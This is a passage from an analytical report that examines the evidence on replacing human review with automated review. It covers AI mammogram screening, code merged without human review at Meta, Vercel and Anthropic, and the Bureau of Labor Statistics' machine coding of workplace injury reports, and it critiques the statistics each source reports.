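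The women rejected AI working alone and disagreed most about triage. Those in favour wanted radiologists to focus their expertise on the difficult scans, and liked that a programme could set the threshold so that AI cleared only very low-risk scans. Opponents thought a person should decide on every mammogram, and evidence of safety did not change their minds. Some women suggested that people check a subset of the scans AI had cleared, which would amount to an audit sample.

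The triage that the Australian women discussed resembles AITIC's. MASAI kept a radiologist on every scan, so it is closer to the option of replacing one of the two readers with AI. Women who preferred that option found it familiar and a reasonable compromise, given the shortage of radiologists. In MASAI, only 172 of 106,106 women opted out, though doing so required them to speak up at the appointment. The Australian sample was small and overrepresented younger and university-educated women, and the discussions took place before MASAI had reported any results.

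## Company records of code merged without human review

Software companies now release unreviewed code on a far larger scale than hospitals have released unread scans. Normally, a programmer submits a change to the code, called a pull request (a diff at Meta), and a colleague reads it before the company merges it into the main codebase. If a merged change causes problems, the company can *revert* it, which restores the old code. Companies also record serious problems as *incidents*. Most companies that have published results use reverts, incidents or both to measure residual error.

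*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's developers each produced 51% more changes than a year earlier, with agents responsible for over 80% of the increase. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which merges some changes without waiting for human review.

### How RADAR routes a change

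To skip human review, a change normally has to pass four stages. If it fails any of them, it goes to a reviewer.

1. The source must be eligible. Many changes come from *runbooks*, standard prompts that have an AI agent do one kind of job, such as deleting code that no longer runs. A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, its changes caused no incidents and people rarely reverted or rejected them. It also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Open-source code and code subject to US financial reporting rules always go to a person.
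2. The Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident, must be below a threshold.
3. A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security flaw, rules the change out.
4. The change must pass fixed automated checks. An approved AI change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

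Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, explain how the Diff Risk Score works. Meta trained a version of its Llama language model on the company's own code changes, then on changes labelled 1 or 0 for risk. For a new change, the score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the two labels. Meta expresses the threshold as a percentile, so P20 admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk. The threshold depends on where the change came from:

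| Source of the change | Threshold | Human review if the change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook with a strong safety record | P50 | None |
| Other AI source | P20 | None |
| Human author | P5 by default | After merging, or none if it meets stricter rules |

Once people have approved a script that makes a fixed mechanical edit, its changes skip both the risk score and the AI review. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has in effect switched off the risk score for AI changes and relies on the AI review.

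A percentile threshold controls how many changes can pass, but not how risky they are. If Meta's changes became riskier overall, the safest half would too, unless Meta kept comparing scores with those of older changes.

### Why RADAR's ratios don't show that skipping review is safe

RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them. Adams and colleagues report a revert rate one third of that for other changes, and an incident rate one fiftieth. (An online explainer, *RADAR*, gives one thirteenth for reverts, which doesn't match the paper.)

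These ratios compare changes that Meta selected for being low-risk with all the rest, so they would look good whether or not human review made a difference. Adams and colleagues want a risk score that can, for example, flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. With a score that good, the flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the others, even if the same people reviewed both groups equally well. If the safer half of changes caused 2% of all incidents, selection alone would produce the fiftyfold gap. RADAR's other filters make a gap of that size plausible, because they favour changes such as comments and formatting that could hardly cause an incident.

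Skipping review could also have caused more incidents despite the low ratios. Suppose that, with human review, the changes RADAR merged would have caused incidents at one hundredth the rate of other changes. Meta's reported ratio of one fiftieth would then mean that skipping review had doubled their incidents. The right comparison is with similar low-risk changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random and that the ratios are not causal estimates.

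Experts at Meta examined every incident, and a footnote in the paper appears to report that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is useful evidence, but it relies on the experts' hindsight, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

RADAR's revert and incident rates also look lower because the paper divides by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that RADAR did not merge. If none of that 38% was ever merged, the revert rate per merged change would be just over half that of other changes, and the incident rate would be about 1/31 that of other changes.

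Meta later loosened a risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, after which the approval rate reached 60%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make RADAR less safe, but the safety figures they give are the same one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,000 changes. A looser threshold should be judged by the changes it newly admits, here those between the two percentiles. These should be riskier than the ones already passing, and a pooled figure could hide a poor record among them. The paper also gives no approval rate for the old threshold, so the gain in coverage is unknown.

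RADAR reportedly cut the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the paper may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a cut of about 77%. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Both figures measure delay, not the hours of work RADAR saved reviewers. Meta has an interest in a good result, since it needs review to keep up with the code its agents write.

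PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, announced in its playbook for AI coding that it would build an open version of RADAR. It would also consider merging code that nobody has read if people have reviewed the program that verifies it, though it had no precedent for this in May 2026. Meta's record is weak evidence for open-source projects because RADAR excludes open-source code. For changes written by people, RADAR also requires the author to have an established role at the company, while open-source projects accept code from strangers.

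### Vercel's comparison of low-risk changes

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using one large codebase that receives over 400 changes a week. A language model rates each change as high or low risk. Changes to payments or security, for example, should rate high, and changes to styling or documentation should rate low. High-risk changes need human approval, as do changes to more than about 100 files or to protected parts of the code. Other changes can merge without it, though their authors can still ask for a review.

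Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that had one. It concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

The data include only two reverts, so they were unlikely to show a difference. If review had no effect, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. At 95% confidence, the data are also consistent with skipping review making a revert 2.7 times as likely. Vercel would need roughly 80,000 changes in each group, or more than seven years at its current pace, to show that skipping review raises reverts by no more than 20%, the margin MASAI used for interval cancers. RADAR has handled up to 25,000 changes a day, so Meta could enrol both groups in about a week.

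The two groups may also have differed from the start. The 513 make up 43% of the low-risk changes, the same share that Vercel says got voluntary reviews. Programmers who asked for a review may have been less sure of their code, which would make the reviewed group riskier and skipping review look safer than it is. But if the teams that asked were more careful, skipping review would look riskier than it is.

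An average over all low-risk changes can also hide a group with worse results, as it did in DelistBench. Vercel's classifier rates 92% of security changes as high risk, so the other 8% could skip review unless they touch a protected file.

Vercel also reports what happened to the work that stayed with people:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer per week | 13 | Just over 5 |
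| Hours to first review of large high-risk changes | 24.7 | 9.0 |
| High-risk changes approved with a rubber stamp | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Security concerns raised in reviews | 6.3% | 27.2% |

The workload figure is the best measure of saved effort in any of these company records. Reviewers probably saved less than 60% of their time, because low-risk changes tend to be quick to review. The rise in security concerns suggests that reviewers looked harder at risky changes, but the agent had also started posting its reasons for each rating, which may have prompted some of the comments. The rate of rubber-stamping hardly changed. During the experiment, one faulty change caused an incident and had to be rolled back. The classifier had rated it high-risk, and a human reviewer had approved it.

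Vercel sells AI tools for developers, including the agent that approved these changes, so it benefits from a favourable result. However, it set limits on reverts and rollbacks in advance, and exceeding them would have stopped the experiment.

Other companies' records provide less evidence. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports no incidents in 500 AI-approved changes at the marketing software company Customer.io, which is consistent with a true incident rate of up to 0.6%. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the customer-service software company approves more than 19% of its changes with no human reviewer. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites Intercom's revert rates for part of its code: 0.53% for AI-written changes and 5.39% for human-written ones. These rates compare human and AI authors rather than levels of review,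 and people may have kept the harder work for themselves. Rewind also cites Intercom's observation that every past outage came from a change a person had approved. If people approved nearly every change at the time, that would be true however well they reviewed.

### The Claude Code team's tiers

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude writes about 90% of the agent's code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) describe a classifier that assigns each change to a tier requiring approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, so a change may merge without a second person reviewing it.

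From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share of changes that were reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the number of reverted changes would have risen by 20%. The team's error rate can therefore fall while its users encounter at least as many faults as before.

These figures combine all the tiers, so they don't show how the changes with no human approver performed. The tiers were also one part of a larger system of checks. Claude now runs the tests and has a second agent review the code before anyone submits a change. More agents then look for bugs and vote on one another's findings, and a separate security review can block the merge. After merging, Anthropic's own staff use new features before customers do. The team also puts changes behind switches that it can turn off quickly. This lets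 it disable a faulty feature without reverting the code, which can by itself lower the revert rate.

The changes may also have been different. *Beyond Code Generation* warns that an agent can raise the number of changes by splitting work into many small ones, each less likely to need reverting. The models that write the code may have improved over the summer too.

A developer who blogs as paddo points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) that every AI reviewer in this system is Claude. In his own work, he has models from other companies check changes that Claude has already reviewed. In 29 of 51 such checks, the other model found a serious bug that Claude confirmed when asked. One bug counted a customer's refund twice, and another let a user read someone else's files. The sample is small, and the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, some of which had gained new code since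 Claude's review. But the result fits the evidence that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Anthropic has a direct commercial interest in the subject. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026, introduced a review product and stated that people still decided whether to approve changes. According to the programmer Simon Willison, people still reviewed critical changes to Claude Code by hand in July, while the team relied increasingly on AI review for the rest. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that Anthropic launched another set of review agents in November.

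### Extra review for the riskiest changes

Meta has run a randomised trial of the opposite policy, adding review where risk is highest. Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned an additional recommended reviewer to half of 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% by Diff Risk Score. Anyone who tried to merge a change in that half without approval from that reviewer or another suitable one saw a warning, which they could override by giving a reason.

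In the group with the extra reviewer, authors abandoned 13% more changes, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%. Reviewers' active reading time rose by 1%, which is surprisingly little for an added reviewer and suggests that many of the added reviewers read quickly or did reading that someone else would have done.

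The trial doesn't report whether the extra review prevented incidents. The lower risk score is encouraging, but a model computes it partly from a change's title, summary and test plan, so authors may be able to lower it somewhat by describing their work better. A second trial, with 5,372 changes, tested a better way of choosing the reviewer. Reviewers spent 11% more time on each change, but there was no clear difference in the share of changes that fell below the high-risk threshold.

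The trial also shows that Meta can randomise reviews and compare thousands of changes within five weeks. Randomly sending some RADAR-approved changes to a human reviewer would provide the comparison missing from the RADAR paper.

### Whether the old review caught anything

Vercel calls its old mandatory review "theater". Reviewers approved over half of the changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) found something similar in 77,949 merged changes from 261 codebases. Reviewers wrote nothing in 62% of approvals, and in 509 cases they approved a change faster than anyone could have read it. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people on code before they approve it, so it has a commercial interest in showing that reviewers don't read the code. At Anthropic, 16% of changes got substantive comments before the company introduced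 its AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards.

Reviewers can read code carefully and still approve it without comment, especially if the code is fine. Adams and colleagues also note that people write better code when they know a colleague will examine it. Comment counts don't measure that benefit, and it might fade only slowly after a company stops requiring review.

Reviewers sometimes ask for changes. In Reviewsaur's data, they formally did so for one in 23 merged changes. The rate for Vercel's low-risk changes was 0.9%, at which reviewers would have asked for changes to about six of the 671 that skipped review. Vercel reverted none of the 671, so any problems reviewers would have raised were either too minor to justify a revert or hadn't yet come to light. At Meta, people revised about 41% of the runbook agent's changes before they were merged. Not all of those changes were low-risk, and some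 of the revisions may have been matters of taste, but the rate suggests that human review had some effect.

*The 80% Threshold* (2026) cites a retrospective in which Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, and concludes that the other two thirds needed human judgment. The finding shows a limit of AI review, but it doesn't show that human review does better, because those bugs reached production and any people who reviewed the code had missed them too.

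None of this evidence shows what share of faults the dropped reviews caught, though a company could measure this by planting known faults, as in an audit sample.

Some also question whether reading code is the right check. Osmani and colleagues argue that asking whether a person read the code is a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. Willison similarly argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. Running the code can expose faults that a reader would miss. This is a good reason to test more, but it justifies dropping human review only if the tests catch the faults that reviewers would have found.

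### What is lost when fewer people read the code

Review also spreads knowledge of the code. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, argues that having to read other people's code and ask them about it was slow but maintained a shared understanding. Osmani and colleagues consider building this understanding one of code review's two jobs. Yet their team claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

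Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off favourable at Meta for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they expect this could shift as RADAR covers more. Vercel addresses the trade-off by making review optional. Its programmers still chose review for 43% of low-risk changes, sometimes to collaborate.

The full-review tier could eventually weaken if reviewers lose knowledge of the code. Meta's system for choosing reviewers for risky changes looks for someone who has written or reviewed changes to the same files and has spent time on the author's earlier work. People gain some of that experience by reviewing routine changes. If AI takes over those reviews, fewer people will be well prepared for risky changes, and their catch rate could fall. None of these companies has measured this effect, and it could take years to show.

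### Faults that reverts and incidents don't record

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. Programmers often write a further change to fix the fault instead. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that teams can fix faults without recording an incident, that some reverts are only precautions, and that it is hard to tell which change caused a fault when several merge close together.

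Some faults do no visible damage for a long time. paddo found a bug that let users read each other's files, and a bug like that might go unnoticed until someone exploited it. Vercel's low-risk category includes features that are still switched off, where a fault can't affect users until someone turns the feature on. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never cause an incident, but it makes later changes slower and riskier.

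Other faults look like ordinary variation, and a company can't revert the change that caused a fault it hasn't detected. In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code's answers had got worse. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it found the complaints hard to tell apart from the normal range of feedback and couldn't reproduce the problems in its tests or its staff's own use.

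Recent changes have also had less time to be reverted. When the number of changes is growing quickly, a large share of them are new, which lowers the revert rate unless the company follows every change for the same length of time. This could explain part of the fall in Claude Code's revert rate, since the September changes were only weeks old when the team published its figures in mid-October.

Meta can already find some of these faults, because when RADAR lets a human-written change merge with review deferred, a person reads it afterwards. The faults those reviewers find would be direct evidence of what RADAR had let through, including faults that never led to a revert, but the outcome measures in the RADAR paper don't include them.

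## Government records of automatic injury coding, 2014 to 2023

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used machine learning to code injury reports since 2014 and has published the share of codes the software assigned in each survey for ten years. Its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects hundreds of thousands of short descriptions of how people were hurt or fell ill at work from about 230,000 workplaces a year. To turn these into statistics, the Bureau gives each case a code for the worker's occupation and up to five codes for the injury.

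Alexander Measure, the Bureau economist who led the work on the software, shows how this looks for one accident. As Measure explains in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a sanitation worker was mopping the floor of a gym, slipped on the wet floor and fractured an arm. The case received these codes:

| Field | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 37-2011 | Janitor |
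| Nature of injury | 111 | Fracture |
| Part of body | 420 | Arm |
| Event | 422 | Fall, slipping |
| Source | 6620 | Floor |

A sixth field, the secondary source, records anything else that contributed, and most cases have none.

Staff used to assign every code by hand. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, recalls that this took a lot of time and that coders in different regions did not code consistently. The Bureau's software, the autocoder, learned from more than a million cases that staff had already coded. For each field, it calculates a probability for every possible code. It assigns the most likely code if that code's probability is above a threshold, and otherwise a person assigns the code.

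### Machine and human accuracy

The Bureau first needed a set of reliably coded cases. Staff drew 1,000 random cases from the 2011 survey, hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who coded it independently (Measure, 2017, *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*). National experts then settled the many disagreements. On average, two regional experts agreed only 70.4% of the time. Some descriptions have no obvious code, such as "firefighter/paramedic", which covers two occupations with separate codes.

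Measure graded the software and the Bureau's original 2011 codes against the settled codes. The original codes had already been through automatic consistency checks and further rounds of human review, so the manual figures below reflect that whole process rather than one clerk's first attempt.

| Field | Manual process | First autocoder | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
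| Nature of injury | 82.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.2% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.7% | 65.8% | 75.8% |

The first autocoder used a simple statistical model, and the Bureau began replacing it with a neural network for the 2018 survey. The neural network's figures come from the 2017 paper, whose figures for manual coding differ by at most 1.6 points. With 1,000 cases, the first autocoder's lead of about three points on part of body and source could be partly due to chance. Its leads on the other three fields are harder to attribute to chance.

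Software could do better than the coders whose work it learned from if their mistakes are scattered, because the most common code for a given wording will then usually be the right one. However, the software would repeat a mistake that most coders make.

The first autocoder's mistakes were also further from the correct code than people's. Measure scored the codes again on their first two digits, which identify a broad group. About 48% of the autocoder's wrong event codes were in the wrong broad group, compared with 38% of people's. People got the broad group right for 82.1% of events and the first autocoder for 81.4%, and people were also slightly more accurate on source. The switch therefore brought no gain in accuracy for anyone who used only the broad groups for those two fields. The neural network was more accurate than the manual process on every field, for both full codes and broad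 groups.

### Choosing the threshold by trying them all

The Bureau tested every threshold from 0 to 100% to find the one with the best overall quality. At each threshold, staff used the software's code for cases above it and the human code for the rest, then compared the combined codes with the experts' codes.

The table below shows how such a sweep works for occupation codes. The totals match the Bureau's accuracy figures for the first autocoder and the manual process, but the split into four groups is invented.

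| Software's probability | Cases | Software right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 150 | 130 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 112 |
| 0.18 | 100 | 18 | 41 |
| All | 1,000 | 743 | 683 |

If people code only the bottom group, 766 cases are coded correctly. If they code the bottom two groups, the total rises to 778, which is more than either the software or people would get right alone. Having them code the 0.75 group as well adds 200 cases to their work and lowers the total to 758. If people code everything, the total falls to 683.

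Handing a case to a person improves quality only if the person is more likely than the software to get it right, so the best threshold is the point where the two are equally likely to be right. This holds even if people's time is free, because a person can make a correct output wrong, as some reviewers do in the tier formulas.

The best threshold is much lower than the 0.90 that Box suggests for documents, because people make mistakes too. If people coded 52.2% of events correctly regardless of difficulty, the best threshold for events would be about 0.52. People probably do worse on the descriptions that are hard for the software, which would make the best threshold even lower. A threshold of 0.90 would have sent people many cases that the software was more likely than they were to code correctly.

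Like any tuned threshold, the one chosen by such a sweep will probably do slightly worse on new cases. The sweep also maximises accuracy without setting a limit on error. Even the neural network got 30% of event codes wrong when it coded everything, which is much better than the manual process but would exceed almost any fixed error limit a bank might set.

### The share coded automatically

The Bureau began cautiously. Oh notes that it first used the software only for review, then expanded its role over several years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the share for each field:

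| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2015 | 60% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% | 25% | 0% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 46% | 0% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 59% | 74% | 0% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% | 71% | 91% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 50% | 73% |
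| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 79% |

Measure's earlier charts swap the 2015 figures for nature and part. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure put the automatic share of the main codes at roughly 85%. That matches the average of his estimates for 2018, but the final figures for that year average 81%.

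The Bureau of Labor Statistics instructs state and regional staff to review and validate every automatically assigned code, according to its handbook page *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. The shares in the table therefore show how often a person had to supply the code, not coverage in the sense of outputs released without a human check. The tier above the threshold is closer to a quick check than to an auto-accept tier.

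### The fall in 2020

The automatic share fell in every field in 2020 and again in the five injury fields in 2023. The Bureau doesn't explain either fall in its table. Its pages on the pandemic and on revised code lists don't mention the autocoder, but they make it possible to test some explanations.

COVID-19 seems the likely explanation for 2020. The list of injury codes had no code for it, so coders used a catch-all for other viral diseases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data* reports 390,020 such cases in private industry, a third of all the cases that kept someone off work. The last published figure for that code, from 2015, was 20, so the autocoder would have had almost no examples to learn from.

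If the software had left all of those cases to people and otherwise worked as before, the automatic share for nature of injury would have dropped from 94% to about 63%. It dropped to 73%, so COVID cases were common enough to explain the whole fall. (This is rough, because the case counts are national estimates and not counts of the forms that staff coded.)

The other fields fit less well. The software should have been able to code the job titles of COVID patients as easily as any others, yet occupation fell by 25 points, more than any other field. Event fell by only 7 points, though COVID cases needed an unusual event code too. Staff might have removed COVID cases from automatic coding altogether, which would have lowered every field by about a third. Occupation would then have been at 60% and source at 47%, close to the actual 65% and 50%, but event would have been at 49%, well below the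 actual 66%. The Bureau does not appear to have said whether it removed them.

A revised code list is a poor explanation for 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* dates the new occupation list to 2019, when the share of occupation codes assigned automatically rose, and the injury codes stayed the same from 2011 to 2022. Staff shortages are also a poor explanation. The Bureau's *Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* acknowledges that the pandemic affected staff availability, but this was true for both the 2019 and 2020 surveys, and having fewer coders is a reason to automate more.

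The shares recovered in 2021, the year the Bureau moved to a newer kind of language model. By then the Bureau also had a year of coded COVID cases that it could have used for training, so it is hard to know how much of the recovery was due to the new model.

### The fall in 2023

The evidence that a revised code list reduced automatic coding is much stronger for 2023. A comprehensive revision of the injury codes took effect that year, and the automatic share fell by 8 to 23 percentage points in all five injury fields. The list of occupations didn't change, and the automatic share for occupation rose by 6 points. A general software fault or a decision to automate less would probably have lowered that share too.

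Oh's slides show the gym accident coded under the new list. The code for the fracture changed from 111 to 124, the fall from 422 to 4312, and the source from "Floor" (6620) to "Surface" (6624). Only the code for the arm, 420, stayed the same. An autocoder trained on the old list would get three of the four injury codes wrong, even if its codes were all correct under that list.

Nature of injury fell furthest, from 95% to 72%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Request for Comment* on the 2020 draft of the revision proposed removing the distinction between repetitive use and a single injury from the nature codes and recording it only under event. That would have merged some of the old codes, which may be harder for software to adapt to than a simple renumbering.

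In 2017, Measure warned that new code lists might force a return to manual coding until the Bureau had enough new examples to train on. The fall in 2023 was much milder than that, since the software still assigned at least 72% of the codes in every field, and his warning is not a statement from the Bureau about what happened that year. The new occupation list in 2019 caused no visible fall, perhaps because its changes, as the Bureau described them, were not extensive.

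### Keeping the threshold up to date

A drop in the automatic share can be a good sign. If the software gives unfamiliar cases low probabilities, the threshold sends them to people, as intended. It is worse if the software gives those cases high probabilities and codes them wrongly, because the automatic share would then stay at 95% while errors rose. An organisation that monitors only this share could mistake that failure for good performance. The medical agent's token probabilities stayed high in this way when Zhang and colleagues withheld patients' histories.

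The best threshold also changes, because it depends on people's accuracy as well as the software's. For COVID cases, the Bureau specified which codes to use for nature, part, event and source. A person who knew the rule should have got nearly all of them right, so the best threshold for those cases would have been close to 1. With a new code list, by contrast, both the coders and the software will make more mistakes for a while, so a threshold chosen under the old list is a poor guide to the point where the two are now equally accurate.

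The reference codes also go out of date when the list of injury codes changes. The experts coded their 1,000 cases from 2011 under the old list, so repeating the sweep for the new codes means paying experts to code a sample again. France's statistics office, Insee, has planned for this in its own switch to a new list of business activities. Its *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* (2025) sets out a year of labelling under both lists, then a year of improving the new classifier, before the full change in 2027.

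To deal with the unexpected, Measure advises moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases to reassess the software continually. The people who code that sample shouldn't see the software's answers. They also need to be more accurate than the ordinary manual process, which got nearly a third of occupations wrong in 2011. Otherwise many of the apparent machine errors would be their own. A sample of 1,000 expert-coded cases would measure an accuracy of 75% to within about three points. That is enough to notice a general decline, but detecting a fault confined to one kind of injury would require a separate sample of those cases.

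A held-back sample that people code independently is also a check on the software learning its own mistakes. As the software assigns more of the codes, more of the cases available for training carry codes that an earlier version assigned. If staff approve that version's mistakes, the next version may learn them.

### What the Bureau has not published

The Bureau does not appear to have published the results of any held-back sample, or the accuracy of its final codes for each year since automation began. Its statement of statistical methods for the 2025 survey, also titled *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, still cites the 2017 paper on autocoding, whose test cases came from 2011. Based on the tests, the final codes probably became more accurate as the software assigned more of them, but outsiders cannot tell by how much, or whether accuracy fell in 2020 and 2023. The thresholds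 the Bureau used are also unpublished, so a change in the automatic share could reflect a change in policy rather than in the cases.

There are also no figures for staff hours. Measure told Nextgov that automation gave staff more time to contact companies whose answers they needed and to review the coded results. This suggests the Bureau moved much of the effort to other work instead of cutting it, which could improve the survey in ways that coding accuracy doesn't reflect.

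The largest gap concerns whether the staff who validate the software's codes make them more accurate. In 2011, the manual process was less accurate than even the first autocoder, so reviewers who overrule the software whenever they disagree could make the data worse. They might be more accurate when they have a suggested code to check, and the experiment Kaplan described could have helped to test this. The Bureau could find out by having experts judge a sample of reviewers' changes from its own records.
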